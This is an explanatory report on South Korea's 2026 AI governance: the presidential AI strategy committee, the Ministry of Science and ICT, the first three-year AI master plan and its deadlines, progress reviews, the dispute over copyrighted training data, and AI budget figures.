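On 3 August 2026, Assembly member Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Their bill was one of nine to amend the Act in about six weeks, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The sponsors argue that the Act has general rules for high-impact AI but no proper safety system for the models themselves. Someone would have to judge which models are dangerous enough, and the institute seems the natural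 candidate.

### The vacancies of 2026

In April and May 2026, two of the three people at the top of AI policy left to run in parliamentary by-elections. Ha resigned as presidential secretary, which also left the committee without its regular secretary and the chief AI officers without their usual chair. Im Mun-young, the committee's standing vice chair, left after Ha.

Bae took over Im's duties in addition to his own, which weakened the committee's ability to check on MSIT. In May the steering committee reviewed the master plan ministry by ministry, according to DigitalToday, so the minister responsible for MSIT's results led the review of them. In its report on the vacancy, ZDNet Korea said that much of the burden of coordination, as well as execution, fell on MSIT.

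President Lee filled both posts on 30 August. Ha, who had lost his election, came back as standing vice chair, a minister-level post, and held his first press conference the next day. The new presidential secretary was Lee Hae-min, an Assembly member from the small Rebuilding Korea Party who had worked at Google for many years. Lee Hae-min had been one of the Assembly's few AI specialists, and some in the industry worried about who would take over that work. The president also created an adviser for large energy and industrial projects, which should leave the AI secretary more time to coordinate ministries.

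Exactly how the three leaders divide the work is still unclear. 장 describes the presidential office as coordinating ministries, the committee as developing long-term strategy and MSIT as carrying out the projects. But in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, Jie (2026) reports that Ha assigned the presidential office both long-term planning and monitoring how ministries implement policy. Ha said the committee had so far concentrated on strategy and now needed to produce results that people could feel.

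That could make the committee's work overlap with MSIT's. At the same press conference, Ha said the government should review whether its project to develop Korean foundation models was still viable, and suggested that the committee's experts could help improve it (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). MSIT runs that project. The day before, ZDNet Korea had warned that the committee and MSIT could end up reviewing the same projects, adding steps before each decision.

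Ha was still in office on 6 November, when the committee adopted a framework for AI legislation across the government. He said members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 AI-related bills, more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate. Under the framework, ministries are to treat the AI Basic Act as the central reference when they write or amend laws in their own fields. If they do, the committee will have strengthened MSIT's position, because other ministries' rules will have to fit a law that MSIT administers.

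## How is the three-year AI plan made, and is it being carried out?

Under Article 6 of the AI Basic Act, the minister of science and ICT drafts the master plan and the committee adopts it by resolution. According to ITIF's summary, the plan must include strategies for training specialists, AI ethics and investment, and a national response to the social changes AI brings.

The Act's fines apply to companies, so a ministry that ignores the plan would not be fined. The pressure on ministries to follow the plan comes from its deadlines, the committee's checks and, since 2026, the government's own performance reviews.

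### How the committee made the first plan

The committee led work on the first plan, which covers 2026 to 2028. At its first meeting, on 8 September 2025, it set the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and chose three policy axes and 12 fields. Over the next three months, its eight subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings. The council of chief AI officers also discussed the plan, and a draft was ready in November.

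The committee explained the draft to 330 organizations on 30 December and received 559 public comments, according to Digital Today. It adopted the final version on 25 February 2026. The names of the committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT are both on the cover.

This reversed the roles in Article 6. The committee broke no rule, since the article came into force only on 22 January, when the draft was about two months old. But it approved a text it had largely written itself, so the plan received less independent review than the Act was meant to ensure. On the other hand, a presidential committee could give orders to the defense ministry or the intelligence service more easily than MSIT could. The next plan, due for 2029, will be the first that the government prepares entirely under Article 6.

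### What the plan orders

The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. Each task begins with the reasons for it, followed by its recommendations. Although they are called recommendations, the plan's summary describes them as measures that ministries must carry out. Most name a responsible ministry and the quarter in which the work is due.

| Policy axis | Fields, with the number of tasks |
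|---|---|
| Building an AI ecosystem (35) | Computing, data and security (11), next-generation technology (3), education and talent (12), AI models (4), regulatory reform (5) |
| Spreading AI through the country (45) | Industry (14), public services (15), regions (5), culture (4), defense (7) |
| Contributing to a global "AI basic society", in which everyone shares AI's benefits (19) | Welfare, work, health, safety and participation (16), international cooperation (3) |

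MSIT leads 121 of the recommendations. The education ministry leads 32, the industry ministry 31, the interior ministry 25 and the defense ministry 23. The committee assigned itself nine.

Most of the three-year plan's deadlines fall in 2026. Ministries had to complete 81 recommendations by the end of March and another 185 by the end of the year, leaving only 60 for 2027 and later. The first deadline came less than five weeks after the plan was adopted, although ministries had known what was in the draft since November. Many of the early recommendations are to write a strategy, a roadmap or a bill. A ministry can finish such a document fairly quickly, but the public may not notice any difference for years.

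Safety takes up a small part of the plan. Judging by their titles, 11 of the 99 tasks concern safety, security or ethics, and five concern regulation. Most of the other 83 are about developing AI, using it or teaching people to use it. Four of the 11 deal with cybersecurity and two with crime and financial fraud. Item 99 deals most directly with the risks of advanced AI models. It gives MSIT and the AI Safety Institute until the end of 2026 to plan regular testing throughout a model's life, and calls for the institute to lead work on a safety framework compatible with foreign rules. Counting titles misses some safeguards inside other tasks. Item 79, for example, requires the defense ministry to test its foundation model and be able to roll it back when errors appear.

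The five regulatory tasks mostly aim to loosen rules. Item 33 calls for AI rules that permit everything they do not expressly forbid, beginning in test zones. This resembles the "allow first, regulate later" principle that lawmakers had dropped from the AI bill. Under item 31, the privacy regulator is to seek a legal change by the end of 2026 to let developers train models on personal data without first disguising people's identities. Developers would need prior approval and would have to work in a secure cloud.

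Item 34, on amending the AI Basic Act, also records that the committee first considered postponing the Act. The committee settled for amending it later because of practical obstacles, including the need to negotiate with the Assembly.

### What the official reviews counted

The only progress figure so far comes from the first review. In April 2026, the 31 lead ministries assessed their own progress, and experts in the committee's 13 subgroups then reviewed it. In May, the committee announced that 288 of the 326 recommendations, or 88 percent, were going as planned and 38 needed more work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026) ("Baek Kyun" is a machine-translation error for Bae Kyung-hoon). For the 38, ministries added missing detail and arranged to work together on shared tasks. They also agreed that they needed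 to secure money in the next year's budget.

"Going as planned" does not mean "finished". Only 81 of the 288 recommendations had come due by the end of March, so at least 207 still had time left. The total does not show how many of the 38 weak ones were among those 81. If all of them were, nearly half of the first deadlines had slipped, but they could also all belong to later quarters. The ministries were also the first to judge their own work, which is a reason to treat a high score with some caution.

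In June the committee published its results for the first nine months. Digital Today reports that by then its subcommittees had met about 300 times, the council of chief AI officers four times and the full committee twice. The achievements included the plan itself and an agreement with two ministries to restrict attachments in hwp, a Korean word-processor format that AI systems have trouble reading.

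The one-year report of 8 September reviewed the work subcommittee by subcommittee. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* lists finished strategies, projects under way and future plans, but does not give the share of recommendations completed. The list includes a strategy for AI in manufacturing, which the plan required the industry ministry to complete by the end of March. The ministry announced it on 29 June, according to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (Kim Don-jeong, 2026), a Korea University overview of government support for AI.

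A public forum on AI was also behind schedule. Item 84 required MSIT to work with the committee to design and build an online platform by the end of September, where citizens, experts and companies could debate AI policy. Three weeks before that deadline, the committee was still promising to develop a prototype. But the government finished its strategy for using AI on major scientific problems in February, within the first-quarter deadline, and launched a cross-ministry body on global AI governance in June, as item 97 appears to require.

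The October amendment on sharing training data through AI Hub matches another recommendation, item 4, which set a mid-2026 deadline for MSIT to have such a bill introduced.

### Chief officers and a superintelligence institute

Item 8 is meant to settle who is in charge of technology, AI and data across the government. The ministries already had chief AI officers, but three laws and four committees divided responsibility for data. On 10 February 2026, the cabinet named the head of the new data ministry, formerly the statistics office, as national chief data officer. The government still had no national chief technology officer, a post Ha Jung-woo had suggested after the data-center fire.

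The committee was to produce a plan for all three roles by the end of June. MSIT and the other ministries would turn it into an implementation plan by the end of September and send bills to the Assembly by the end of December. Until the law changed, MSIT was to run the chief technology officer system under a presidential decree.

The plan for the three roles is not among the results announced in June and September, as reported by Digital Today and Money Today. The committee probably missed the deadline, which fell while Bae was standing in as vice chair. It may have finished the plan without announcing it, but that seems unlikely because it announced even an agreement on file formats. A delay would also hold up the ministries, whose own plan and bills depend on the committee's plan. The bills are due by the end of this month.

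Item 13 calls for a national superintelligence institute. The committee argues that public institutes, companies and universities each do small pieces of research on advanced AI, with no long-term national program behind them. MSIT was to agree on a founding plan with the budget ministry by the end of June, covering money, top researchers, legal changes and the institute's independence. It was then to open the institute by the end of December. That deadline has not yet passed, but the September results in Money Today do not mention the institute.

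They do mention a separate institute for AI in science, which MSIT was supposed to establish by the end of March under item 7. In September, the committee said it had supported the planning of that institute. If the institute had got no further than planning by then, it looks doubtful that the superintelligence institute will open this month.

### The committee's own nine recommendations

The committee can fairly blame a ministry for some delays, but the committee itself is responsible for nine of the recommendations. The table compares these nine with the results the committee has announced. "None announced" means that the two newspapers' accounts of the June and September reports mention no result.

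| What the committee must do | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for finding and disclosing security flaws (item 9) | March 2026 | Published on 25 February |
| Redesign of state information systems (item 63) | March 2026 | Adopted on 25 February |
| Council on AI law (item 34) | March 2026 | Council not announced; framework for AI legislation adopted on 6 November |
| Plan for chief technology, AI and data officers (item 8) | June 2026 | None announced |
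| Plan to combine ministries' AI training programs (item 23) | June 2026 | None announced |
| New purchasing and staffing system for government AI (item 63) | June 2026 | None announced |
| System for evaluating ministries' AI policies (item 57) | June 2026 | Evaluation in use by the end of August, according to Ha |
| National structure for AI standards (item 97) | September 2026 | Begun by 8 September |
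| Yearly check on ministries, with a public white paper from 2027 (item 57) | Every year from 2026 | First-quarter check in April; white paper still to come |

The two clearest successes date from the day the committee adopted the plan, so the work was done before the deadlines were official. The three items with no announced result would all rearrange programs, staff or powers among ministries. Such changes unsurprisingly take longer than producing a roadmap, but they are also where a presidential committee should be most useful.

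The evaluation system gives the committee more influence over ministries. Item 57 provided for using the results from 2027 in performance reviews, budgets, research funding and bonuses. The performance reviews already affect the promotion of senior officials. On 31 August 2026 Ha said that the committee's evaluation would count in ministries' reviews from 2026, a year earlier than planned. He said the committee would also examine how necessary ministries' AI policies are when they prepare their budgets. Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a major mechanism to lead policy coordination". He added that the council of chief AI officers resolves most of the sharp disagreements.

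A ministry whose reputation is at stake has more reason to meet a deadline, but also more reason to describe a half-finished job as "going as planned". The committee's experts will therefore have to check the ministries' self-assessments more strictly than when little depended on them.

Ha also wants to keep updating the plan, according to Money Today. Some revision is sensible because the field moves so fast. ITIF makes a similar point about Article 13 of the Act, preferring a flexible research roadmap to priorities fixed by law. But if the committee changes deadlines, it should keep the original ones visible so that people can tell whether a target was revised or missed.

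### The dispute over copyrighted works

Even an efficient ministry could not carry out some recommendations alone. Item 32, for example, is meant to settle when AI developers may train models on copyrighted works. Korean law has a fair-use exception, but it is unclear whether it covers training, so developers have to seek permission from each rights holder or accept the legal risk.

The plan distinguishes three cases:

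- Where a market already exists, as for news, books and broadcasts, the government would help developers and rights holders trade.
- Where there is no market, creators could mark their works as closed to AI training. Developers could use unmarked works first and pay later, and would have to be open about their training data.
- For models with a large public benefit, such as the national foundation model, the government would make fair use work as the law intends.

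The second case is the hardest. If silence counts as permission, creators have to find out about the system and act before their work is used, and being paid only afterwards leaves them little bargaining power. If developers have to ask first, large companies can probably manage, but smaller ones may go without good data. The Ministry of Science and ICT and the committee stress the latter problem, but acknowledge that similar exceptions abroad have drawn criticism since generative AI spread.

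The committee held an open meeting with associations and other organizations on 15 January. On 26 February, a day after the plan's adoption, it agreed on four core tasks with the ministers of science and culture, according to Digital Today. The plan gave the culture ministry until the end of June to prepare a reform and until the end of September to send the Assembly a copyright bill. MSIT was to follow by the end of December with a bill on models of public benefit, taking account of progress on the copyright bill. Both ministries first need "sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators. That requirement protects creators from a quick decision made without them, but it also lets either side delay the bills past their deadlines.

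### How much money follows the plan?

The committee's own count of the 2026 AI budget, published on 4 March 2026, was 9.9 trillion won (about 6.6 billion US dollars) for 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies. That is slightly below the figure ITIF reported in September 2025, but about three times the 2025 budget. Publishing the projects together was useful because companies could see what the whole government intended to fund.

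MSIT received 5.1 trillion won of this, or 51 percent, according to Kim. The industry ministry received 1.7 trillion and the small business ministry 0.9 trillion. The education ministry leads more recommendations than either of those ministries but is not among the three largest spenders. The largest new program, worth 2.1 trillion won, is for computing power.

Kim also describes a quick and visible result from item 46, under which the budget ministry was asked to coordinate support for products that combine AI with existing goods and services. On 19 June, 11 ministries selected 229 products and services for 754 billion won in support, aiming to get them to market within one or two years.

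MSIT alone has planned 9.43 trillion won for 2027, nearly as much as the whole government's AI budget for 2026, if the two figures cover the same kinds of project. Item 1 of the plan requires at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028. Asia Business Daily reported in May that the government had distributed 13,000 GPUs, although the three shares it lists add up to only 10,000.
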